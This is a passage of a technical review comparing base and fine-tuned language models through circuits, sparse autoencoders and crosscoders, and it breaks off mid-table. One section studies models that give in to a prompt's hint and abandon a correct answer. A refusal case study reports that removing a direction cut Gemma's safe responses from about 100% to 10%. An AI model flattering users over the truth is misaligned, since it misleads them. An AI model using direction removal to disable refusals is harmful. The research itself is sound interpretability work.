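Ablating the English neurons lowered the English test score by 11.0 points in the base model but only 3.1 in the chat model, even though Thakur and Khoury's shuffling test showed that the two models have nearly the same feed-forward weights. Chat training may have enabled other parts of the model to compensate, or ablation may have damaged the base model's handling of multiple-choice questions more than its English.

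### Earlier circuit studies: entity tracking and arithmetic

Most studies that intervene on base and tuned models examine attention heads, not neurons. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, and it adds a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens to the current token's residual stream. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components that can perform a task when everything else is ablated.

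In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues found such a circuit in the original Llama-7B. The model reads a description of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q") and then has to say what one of them contains. The circuit has 72 attention heads. Some find the position of the right object, others pass that position on, and the rest retrieve the object there. With every other head fixed at its average output, the circuit scored 66%, the same as the whole model.

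The same 72 heads recovered 97% of the full model's accuracy in Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on user conversations, and 88 and 89% in two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. The arithmetic models scored 82% with all their heads and 72 or 73% with only the original circuit, so after fine-tuning those heads alone outperformed the entire base model. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus a hundred more.

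The researchers used cross-model patching to copy the outputs of the object-fetching heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B. Accuracy rose to the tuned model's level, which showed that the improvement came from those outputs. The result is also evidence that training didn't rotate the residual stream substantially, because Llama-7B's later layers couldn't have used the outputs if it had.

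Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that such studies choose tasks the base model can already do. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic that the base models mostly got wrong. One model's accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 rose from 18% to about 80%. They treated the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They estimated each edge's importance from gradients and defined the circuit as the top 5% of edges. From one checkpoint to the next, edges entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of nodes.

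This suggests that training reconnected existing components, but nodes are more stable partly because of how the circuit is defined. A node normally stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If training replaces ten of a node's 20 edges in the circuit, ten edges are lost and ten are gained, but the node still counts as unchanged. The graph is also too coarse to show individual neurons, because such analyses usually treat a whole feed-forward layer as one node.

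### Conflicts between the prompt and memory

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, September 2026) compares base and instruct models on a task where instruction tuning clearly changes behaviour. Each prompt makes a false statement and then asks for the fact, as in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can follow the prompt or rely on what it learned in pretraining. The study tests whether tuning replaces the components that settle this conflict ("rewiring") or only changes how strongly they act ("gating").

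The base models of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B followed the false statement in 65 to 87% of cases, compared with 22 to 37% for their instruct versions. But when the false statement came in a fluent passage with supporting details, both versions followed it at least 88% of the time.

Despite the change in behaviour, mostly the same heads were important in the base and instruct models. The Jaccard index between their top heads was 0.60 for Qwen, 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma. For their top 50 edges, it was 0.39, 0.61 and 0.54, which means that the two lists shared 28, 38 and 35 edges. The Jaccard index gives a lower figure for the same partial overlap than the top-k share used for neuron lists.

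The edge result depends on the cut-off. For the top 10 edges, the overlap is 0.67 in all three families, which is high by the study's own rule. For the top 1,000, it falls to between 0.35 and 0.47. Pandere and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 50 in advance and describe the wiring as preserved in Llama and ambiguous in the other two. Even the lowest overlaps are far above chance, because each model has at least 87,000 edges.

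They then intervened on two sets of heads in each of the six models: five that favour the prompt and five that favour memory. In separate tests, they amplified each set's output, fixed it at its average and set it to zero. All 36 tests changed the model's reliance on the prompt in the predicted direction. They compare this with 36 coin tosses, which overstates the evidence because each set of heads was used in three tests. Better evidence is that intervening on random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average.

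Fixing the five prompt-following heads at their average output reduced prompt-following by a smaller absolute amount in the instruct models, which rarely follow the prompt even without the intervention. Dividing each drop by the model's original rate removes most of the difference.

| Model family | Drop in base model | Share of original rate | Drop in instruct model | Share of original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
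| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 points | 46% | 10 points | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41 points | 64% | 12 points | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83 points | 95% | 34 points | 92% |

In relative terms, then, these heads were almost as important after tuning as before. This supports gating better than the overlap figures alone do. (The heads ablated in each model appear to come from its own ranking, so this isn't a strict transfer test like Le and Li's.)

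According to the study, tools made for base models should carry over to their instruct versions. That is reasonable for attention heads in this task, though the study did not test it by moving any tools between models. It is much less certain for neurons, because all the overlap figures for components concern heads, and a layer's heads could keep their roles while thousands of neurons in the next feed-forward layer changed theirs. Both versions also received the same text without a chat template, which is not how people usually use an instruct model.

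### Changes in what reaches the heads

The missing chat template may matter a great deal. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B". Base models often did this in plain text. In chat format, most of them could barely answer the questions, so they had few correct answers to abandon. A comparison in chat format alone would have suggested that post-training caused the behaviour.

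The attention heads responsible for giving in to the hint mostly existed before post-training. In three of five aligned models, resetting eight heads to their outputs without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of heads. The researchers then copied the base model's query and output weights for such heads into aligned models. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it writes. The aligned models still gave in about as often, so these weights didn't account for the difference between base and aligned behaviour.

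Much of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models lay in the input to the attention heads. Fine-tuning base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, made it give in to hints during chat as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Adding a single direction to the base model's residual stream at layer 12 had a similar effect. With this change, the base model gave in on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the fully fine-tuned model, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly without a hint.

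Gupta and colleagues also compared models before and after a final RL stage, which strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 tests. In two pairs of models, they ran each model with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the relevant heads. If $S$ is how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong answer, the share of the difference that moved with the attention patterns is

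$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swapped}}-S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}}-S_{\text{own}}}$$

The score was between 0.61 and 0.73, whichever model received the swap. Some random sets of layers initially scored as high, but they included a layer containing one of the circuit's main heads. After the researchers excluded such layers, none of 20 new random sets per pair exceeded 0.3. In one pair, changing attention only at the heads that read the hint did not move behaviour towards the other model. So these heads gained influence over answers mainly because earlier layers had changed.

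This resembles an older finding from small synthetic tasks. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered the capabilities from pretraining and usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they called a "wrapper". Further training on a related task brought a hidden capability back within a few gradient steps. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* reports these results, and a workshop version, *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, summarises them. Lee and colleagues noted that these wrappers were in late layers, whereas DPO had spread its changes through the whole model. They suggested that DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model might explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

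### When later layers give an old direction a new effect

A component's effect can also change because later layers respond to it differently. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found an apparent case of this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason step by step. Such models often backtrack, writing "Wait" and trying another approach.

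The researchers collected 300 reasoning traces from the trained model and ran them through both models. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the trained model backtracked, then subtracted the average over all the traces. The resulting two directions, one per model, had a cosine similarity of 0.74, far higher than unrelated directions would have.

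Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more, and the effect was about as large as that of adding the reasoning model's own direction. Adding either direction to the base model produced no backtracking. The base direction did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so later layers of the reasoning model must have turned it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training put an existing representation to a new use.

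The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of models. Adding random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though much less than the base direction did, so the model may be generally inclined to backtrack when something disturbs it. The direction was also present in much of the model's ordinary text, including places where no backtracking followed, so it can't be the whole mechanism. The direction lies in the residual stream, which many neurons read from and write to, so the result doesn't identify any neuron with a new role.

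It does show how a neuron's label could stay accurate but no longer predict the neuron's effect on behaviour. If a neuron's value vector points along this direction, a description of the inputs that activate it might be equally accurate in both models, but forcing the neuron on could cause backtracking in only one of them. In the approximation for a neuron's effect, training would have changed $g$ and left $m_i$ and $v_i$ alone, whereas DPO changed mainly $m_i$. Comparing weights would miss both changes, and comparing activations would miss the change in $g$. Testing whether a neuron can be used to control a deployed model therefore requires intervening on it in that model.

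## Sparse autoencoders carried over from the original model to the fine-tuned one

Testing directions one at a time by intervention is slow, and a single layer may have tens of thousands worth checking. An SAE identifies many of them at once, but often the only SAE available is for the base model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models, six of them base versions. Google DeepMind made separate SAEs for the pretrained and instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, but few developers can afford this. Many researchers therefore apply a base model's SAE directly to the tuned model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, applies base-model SAEs to Gemma-2-9B-IT and cites experiments from 2024 to justify this.

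This shortcut also tests whether fine-tuning has rotated the residual stream, because an SAE's directions are fixed once its training ends.

### Why a rotation would break the dictionary

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use an SAE of this form:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

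TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each row $w_j$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction that latent $j$ detects. If fine-tuning rotated the stream by $Q$, every activation $x$ would become $Qx$, and (ignoring the constant terms) latent $j$ would compute

$$w_j\cdot(Qx)=(Q^{\top}w_j)\cdot x$$

The latent would then respond to whatever the base model had stored along $Q^{\top}w_j$. After a large random rotation, that direction is almost at right angles to $w_j$, so the latent would lose nearly all of its old signal. The decoder would still write its output along the old directions. The transfer experiments do not correct for such a rotation.

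Good reconstruction alone doesn't quite rule out a rotation, since a large dictionary may build the rotated activation from other latents. Suppose two latents represent the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The activation $(1,0)$ needs only the first latent. Rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes $(0.71,0.71)$, which the SAE can reconstruct perfectly, but only with both latents. If TopK allows just one, the SAE loses half of the squared length. Researchers testing transfer therefore have to report the number of active latents as well as the reconstruction error.

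The test also provides only limited evidence about neurons. Reordering a layer's neurons leaves the residual stream unchanged, so an SAE trained on the stream can't detect it. A successful transfer does support the assumption behind comparing neurons' weights, which is that a direction in the tuned model's stream means roughly what it meant in the base model's.

Researchers use "transfer" for three different outcomes: the dictionary as a whole still reconstructs the activations, a particular latent still fires on the same inputs, or the latent's label still describes those inputs correctly. Most of the published evidence concerns reconstruction.

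### Reconstruction in the 2024 experiments

In 2024, a team of interpretability researchers trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, for three pairs of models. Each SAE covered the residual stream at a middle layer, and the training text came from the Pile, a large public collection. They then ran both SAEs on the chat model and took two main measurements. The first is the share of variance explained:

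$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. For the second, they replaced $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the middle of the model's computation, let the later layers continue from there, and recorded how much the next-token loss rose.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active latents per token | Added loss | Variance explained |
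|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | 27 | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Gemma 2B (first version) | Base | 219 | 6.99 | −1,499% |
| Gemma 2B (first version) | Chat | 60 | 0.06 | 79.1% |

For Mistral, the base SAE did nearly as well as the one made for the chat model, though it needed about a quarter more latents. For Qwen, the base SAE added less loss than the chat model's SAE, though it explained much less of the variance. These results are strong evidence against a large rotation of the stream at those layers. They also provide evidence beyond the high cosine similarities between raw activations, which a few very large components can dominate. Explained variance is calculated after subtracting the average activation, which removes the part of those components that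 is the same for every token.

The transfer clearly failed for Gemma 2B. A negative value means that the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average, and here the error was 16 times the variance. The researchers linked the failure to an unusually large difference between the base and chat weights. A change in the activations' average or scale would also make the wrong latents fire, so the failure doesn't show that training rotated the residual stream. Fitting the best rotation between the two models' activations before applying the SAE would help distinguish these explanations.

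The figures in the table also leave out the tokens with extremely large activations, which make up under 1% of the total. Most of them are line breaks or mark the beginning of a text. When the researchers included them, the variance that the base SAE explained in the Mistral chat model fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. Training the base SAE further on 5 million tokens raised the figure to 65.4%, close to the chat SAE's 69.4% on the same tokens. Training the chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens.

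### How much a good reconstruction score means

Many studies convert the added loss into a percentage of loss "recovered", where 0% is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. For Mistral this baseline is 10.37, the same as the loss from guessing evenly among the model's 32,000 tokens, so almost any sensible reconstruction scores well. When the Mistral chat model processed its own answers to instructions, the base SAE recovered 97.4% even though it tripled the loss, from 0.16 to 0.49. The fairer comparison is with the chat SAE, which raised the loss to 0.46, and by that standard the base SAE still transferred well.

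Explained variance has a different weakness, in that a few huge coordinates can dominate it and hide errors in the rest of the activation. If those coordinates hold 99% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces them exactly and captures only half of the remaining variance has a total error of 0.5%, but an error of 50% on the part that varies with meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both errors for each of 44 released SAEs.

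*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a last-layer SAE from *Qwen-Scope*, trained on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to the instruct version of the model. The SAE explained only 50% of the variance, and its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the original activations. An earlier check gave 82% and 0.90, but it accidentally used activations from four blocks lower in the model. Both checks appear to have used the same SAE. If they did, the SAE scored better on a layer it wasn't trained on, so a high score is weak evidence that an SAE fits the activations in detail. The 50% is also hard to interpret because the study gives no figure for the base model on the same prompts.

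Later experiments with proper baselines mostly support the 2024 result. *Gemma Scope* tested base SAEs on text generated by Gemma 2 9B IT and found that they added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model, though they did less well on unexplained variance. The paper suggests that this is because fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that features stay stable through post-training in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of generating text from left to right.

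Galichin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families at three depths each. Switching from web text to chat text in the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Then switching from the base model to the chat model raised it by another 2 to 3%, so the type of text accounted for more of the loss than post-training did. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, although they had seen a quarter as many tokens. The transferred SAEs lost very little in the Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers attribute to the amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

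### Latents that fire on different inputs

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct two models' activations equally well while using different latents for each. To test individual latents, a researcher has to run the same text through both models and compare when each latent fires.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project that followed the 2024 experiments, compared the activations of about 1,000 latents in each of two pairs of models. Between Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on maths, the average correlation for the same latent was 0.958. Between the first Gemma 2B and a version tuned on instructions and then on Python code, it was only 0.39, and reconstruction failed completely. About 10% of the latents in the Gemma pair still had correlations above 0.8. According to the project, this may be noise, and some of the latents fired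 on only a few of the 256,000 tokens, which makes a high correlation more likely to occur by chance.

Galichin and colleagues looked instead at the tokens where a base model's activations differed most from those of its chat version. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through each pair of models and kept the tokens with a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17% of the total, depending on depth. On these tokens, the Jaccard index between the sets of latents active in the two models ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each set contains exactly 100 latents, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. The researchers call this feature drift. In their account, fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features fire and creates few new ones.

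To show that the SAE still describes these tokens properly, they divided its error on the chat activation by the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

They obtained values between 0.3 and 0.7 and took anything below 1 as support for drift. But this test is easy to pass on tokens chosen for their large differences. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance equal to 20% of their squared length. An SAE that misses 14% of the squared length would therefore score 0.7 or less on every selected token, whatever caused the difference.

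The overlap figures are better evidence, but they also come from the least similar tokens, and near-ties at the cut-off can cause turnover, as they can in neuron rankings. The selection of tokens also explains why these figures look so much worse than the correlation of 0.958, which covers all tokens of a different model. Random shifts of the same size would be a useful control, both here and for Chopra's runs on Gemma 3 1B, which also showed similar activations but dissimilar latents. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found the same gap outside language models. After regularised fine-tuning, a CLIP model, which matches images with captions, had a CKA of 1.0 with its original but a feature overlap of only 0.67.

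*Feature Drift* includes a case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers ranked the latents of one base SAE separately for the base and chat models, by how much more they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 latents. Two random lists of that length would share about 0.06 latents on average, so the lists are related, but the base list misses nearly all the latents that respond most to harmful requests in the chat model. The latents on the chat list matter for refusal, since removing a direction built from them cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base list left it at about 70%.

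Part of the turnover may come from the prompts, because the chat model received its usual template and the base model a plain format. The study also can't rule out that refusal needed new features. An SAE trained on the base model can describe the chat model only with the base model's directions, so anything new ends up in the error or spread over old latents. The direction built from the 64 chat latents had a cosine of 0.51 with the measured refusal direction, which leaves about three-quarters of the measured direction's squared length unexplained. Jointly trained dictionaries try to solve this problem.

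### Stale dictionaries and retraining

If a transferred SAE does badly, a remedy that takes little compute is to continue training it on the new model. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested how well this works when a model changes repeatedly. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time on about 5 million tokens of the previous generation's output. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same amount of human-written text. By the fifth generation, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on real text was 2.13 times that of the comparison model for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

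The original SAEs became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations of the models trained on their own output. In Gemma, the damage was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Further training of the SAEs removed nearly all of the reconstruction gap in both models.

Gupte and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity and simply projects activations onto a limited set of directions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new activations, and $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the projections best suited to the old and new models, then the cost of keeping the old dictionary is

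$$S=\mathrm{tr}\big[(P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{old}})\,\Sigma\big]$$

For example, suppose the activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary contains only the first axis. The error is 1. If training rotates the activations by 30 degrees, the old dictionary's error rises to 3, which is 2 more than the error of an updated dictionary.

Updating the dictionary doesn't guarantee that its latents keep their old roles. If $W$ holds the dictionary's directions as columns at right angles to each other, any rotation $Q$ of those directions among themselves gives the same reconstruction:

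$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top}=WQQ^{\top}W^{\top}=WW^{\top}$$

But the latents change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. If one latent carried all the information about a text's topic, a 45-degree rotation with another latent would spread it equally over both. A probe that uses all the latents can undo this mixing, but a probe that uses only one can't. Sparsity makes mixing less likely in a real SAE, because spreading information takes more active latents, but it doesn't rule it out.

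The Pythia results fit this account. The researchers trained probes on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a programming language or the topic of a news story. Probes that could use every latent did about as well as in the comparison model, but those limited to the best one, two or five latents did worse with each generation. Retraining the SAE didn't fix this. In Gemma, retraining repaired much of the loss at the middle layer, and the other layers showed no clear trend. Each line of models had only one training run, and five rounds of training on unfiltered output are harsher than ordinary post-training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chat models. Someone who retrains an SAE, including one for a chat model, should still test its latents again as well as its reconstruction error.

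One such test compares each latent's decoder direction before and after retraining. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs made for Llama 3.1 8B, which they retrained on a version of the model that also accepts images. The directions stayed closely aligned with the old ones in all layers when they used only text tokens, but many directions in the early layers rotated a long way when they used image tokens. The old dictionary therefore suited the new model's text tokens much better than its image tokens.

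### Whether the old label still holds

A latent's label can become wrong even when its old and new activations are highly correlated. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 on 1,000 tokens of French legal text and on nothing else in a sample of 256,000 tokens. After fine-tuning, it fires just as strongly on those tokens, but it also fires with strength 3 on 1,000 tokens of polite refusals. The correlation between its old and new activations is 0.958, the same as the Mistral average, but the label "French legal text" is now wrong for half of the tokens that activate it.

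The correlation can also fall while the label remains correct, for example if fine-tuning weakens a latent so that only the clearest examples of French legal text still activate it.

The course project didn't include a review of the texts that activate its latents after fine-tuning, so its correlations don't show whether the old labels still fit. Researchers could check this directly with the method they already use to score automatic labels. Someone writes a description from the texts that activate a latent in the base model, and a human or AI judge uses it to predict which new texts activate that latent in the base model and in the tuned one. Comparing the judge's accuracy on the two models would separate labels that have gone out of date from labels that were poor to begin with. The new texts should include chats in the model's own template, since switching from web text to chat text damaged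 reconstruction more than switching models did in *Feature Drift*.

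## Crosscoders: learning one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, unlike a transferred SAE, learns one dictionary from the base and chat models together and gives every latent a separate direction in each model. Researchers can use it to count the features two models share and to check whether a shared feature has the same direction in both.

### One set of latents, two decoders

To train a crosscoder, a researcher runs the same text through both models and records the activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ at the same layer. Latent $j$ has a single activation, which depends on both:

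$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big)$$

It also has two decoder vectors, one for each model's reconstruction. Leaving out constant terms:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their loss is

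$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

The last term keeps the latents sparse. It adds the lengths of the two decoders instead of taking the length of the two combined into one vector. If a latent has a chat decoder of length 1, giving it a base decoder of length 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1, but would raise the length of the combined vector by only 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes a decoder to zero when the latent is of little use for that model.

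Researchers sort the latents by relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

This measure is 0 if only the base decoder has any length, 1 if only the chat decoder does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6 and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. A "chat-only" latent can therefore have a base decoder up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder. Some other studies divide one length by the sum of both, which gives 0.83 instead of 0.9 for a latent at that limit. Cut-offs from different papers therefore aren't interchangeable. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this second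 version to $M$ models, so a latent that all of them use equally scores $1/M$ for each.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand specific latents, together about 1% of the dictionary. They presented this as preliminary work and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B. Of that crosscoder's 16,384 latents, about 225 were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

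### What a shared latent shows about the axes

The relative norm can't show that 99% of the dictionary stayed fixed. Suppose post-training had rotated the whole residual stream by $Q$, so that $h^{\text{chat}}=Qh^{\text{base}}$. The crosscoder could set $e_j^{\text{chat}}=Qe_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}=Qd_j^{\text{base}}$ for every latent. Each latent would fire on the same tokens as it would without the rotation, both reconstructions would be equally good, and every relative norm would be exactly 0.5. A crosscoder matches features across the two models by the inputs they are active on, whatever their directions in each model.

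The cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors depends on the rotation. Turning one of them by 45 degrees would lower the similarity from 1 to 0.71, and a large random rotation would bring it close to 0.

This happened in an experiment on unrelated models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model separately on the same kinds of text. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though each one's two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero. In a later version, some shared latents had cosines near −1.

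The results for base and chat models are very different. In Claude 3 Sonnet, almost all the shared latents had closely aligned decoders, although a few thousand had very low or negative cosines. The Gemma replication also found close alignment with a few exceptions. Minder and colleagues trained two larger crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The cosine was above 0.9 for 90% of the shared latents in one crosscoder and 61% in the other. For comparison, two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

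A large rotation of the whole stream would have lowered nearly all of these cosines together. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that larger rotations shift the distribution of cosines lower. In small Claude-like models, they found a peak near 1 with a broad tail reaching below zero. The low-cosine latents often fired on a single token in a specific context. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they explain the low cosines as the tuned model using an old concept in a new way, but neither group tested this on individual latents.

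The exact percentages are less reliable. The 90% and 61% figures come from the same layer of the same two models, so the difference between them must come from the crosscoders. The first crosscoder also has more aligned latents in absolute terms, about 48,000 against 38,000, so its higher percentage isn't just the result of excluding more doubtful latents from its shared group. Minder and colleagues also started each latent's two decoders from identical vectors, which may leave some cosines higher than the data require. A cosine of 0.9 still allows an angle of 26 degrees. The result rules out a wholesale change of axes at this layer, but not a moderate one.

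Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder across all the layers of a single 18-layer model. Most features' directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, though less than expected by chance. Because directions can change this much within one model, the close agreement between base and chat models at the same layer is more informative.

### Two ways a shared feature can look new

People most want to find model-specific latents, because these latents might be features that post-training created. Minder and colleagues showed two ways in which the original loss makes many latents look model-specific when they are not.

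They call the first "complete shrinkage." Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model's activation and 0.4 in the base model's, and the sparsity penalty is 1 per unit of length. Including the feature fully in the base reconstruction adds a penalty of 0.4 to the loss, while leaving it out adds only $0.4^2=0.16$ in squared error. Including part of it also adds more than 0.16. For the chat model, including half of the feature lowers the loss from 1 to 0.75. The latent therefore ends up with a chat decoder and no base decoder, so it looks chat-only even though the base model has the feature at 40% of the chat model's strength.

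The second is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can replace one shared latent with two, a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire on the same tokens. If the activation is 2 and each decoder has length 1, the penalty is $2\times(1+1)=4$ for the shared latent and $2\times1+2\times1=4$ for the pair. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Decoupling is especially likely when a feature is active in both models on some texts and in only one of them on others, because the two model-specific latents then make a third, shared latent unnecessary.

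Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in Gemma in which a base-only latent and a chat-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. For those pairs, the two models seem to represent a concept the same way but use it on different inputs. *Feature Drift* reached the same conclusion from transferred SAEs.

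Decoupling may also have inflated the early counts for Claude. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of base-only and tuned-only features, which often fired in similar contexts. They reproduced this pattern on artificial data by letting the same feature fire at partly different times in the two models. The Gemma replication did not show the same balance, so the balance can't be a general property of crosscoders.

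### A scaling test for false chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues check a chat-only latent by asking how much of its chat direction the base model's activations contain when it fires. They find the multiple $\beta$ that fits best over many tokens:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\lVert\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

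The second multiple, $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, comes from the same calculation on the chat model's activations. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and the feature is present at full strength on all 100 in the chat model but on only 30 in the base model. Then $\nu_j=0.3$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

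Two further versions of the ratio, one for the base model's reconstruction error and one for its reconstruction, identify the cause. The missing feature should appear in the error after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after decoupling, because another latent supplies it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

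### Gemma 2 2B with and without the artefacts

To fix this, they enforce sparsity with BatchTopK instead. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the latent activations with the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so it doesn't force a weak base decoder to zero. A decoupled pair uses two of the $nk$ places where a shared latent uses one, so training favours the shared latent.

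The table compares two crosscoders trained on the same web and chat text. Each has 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder uses the original penalty.

| Gemma 2 2B | Relative norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Changing the sparsity rule removed 96% of the chat-only latents and nearly all the base-only ones. The researchers repeated the comparison on four other model pairs and counted a latent as falsely tuned-only if its scaling ratio was above 0.6.

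| Training step | L1: tuned-only latents | False | BatchTopK: tuned-only latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
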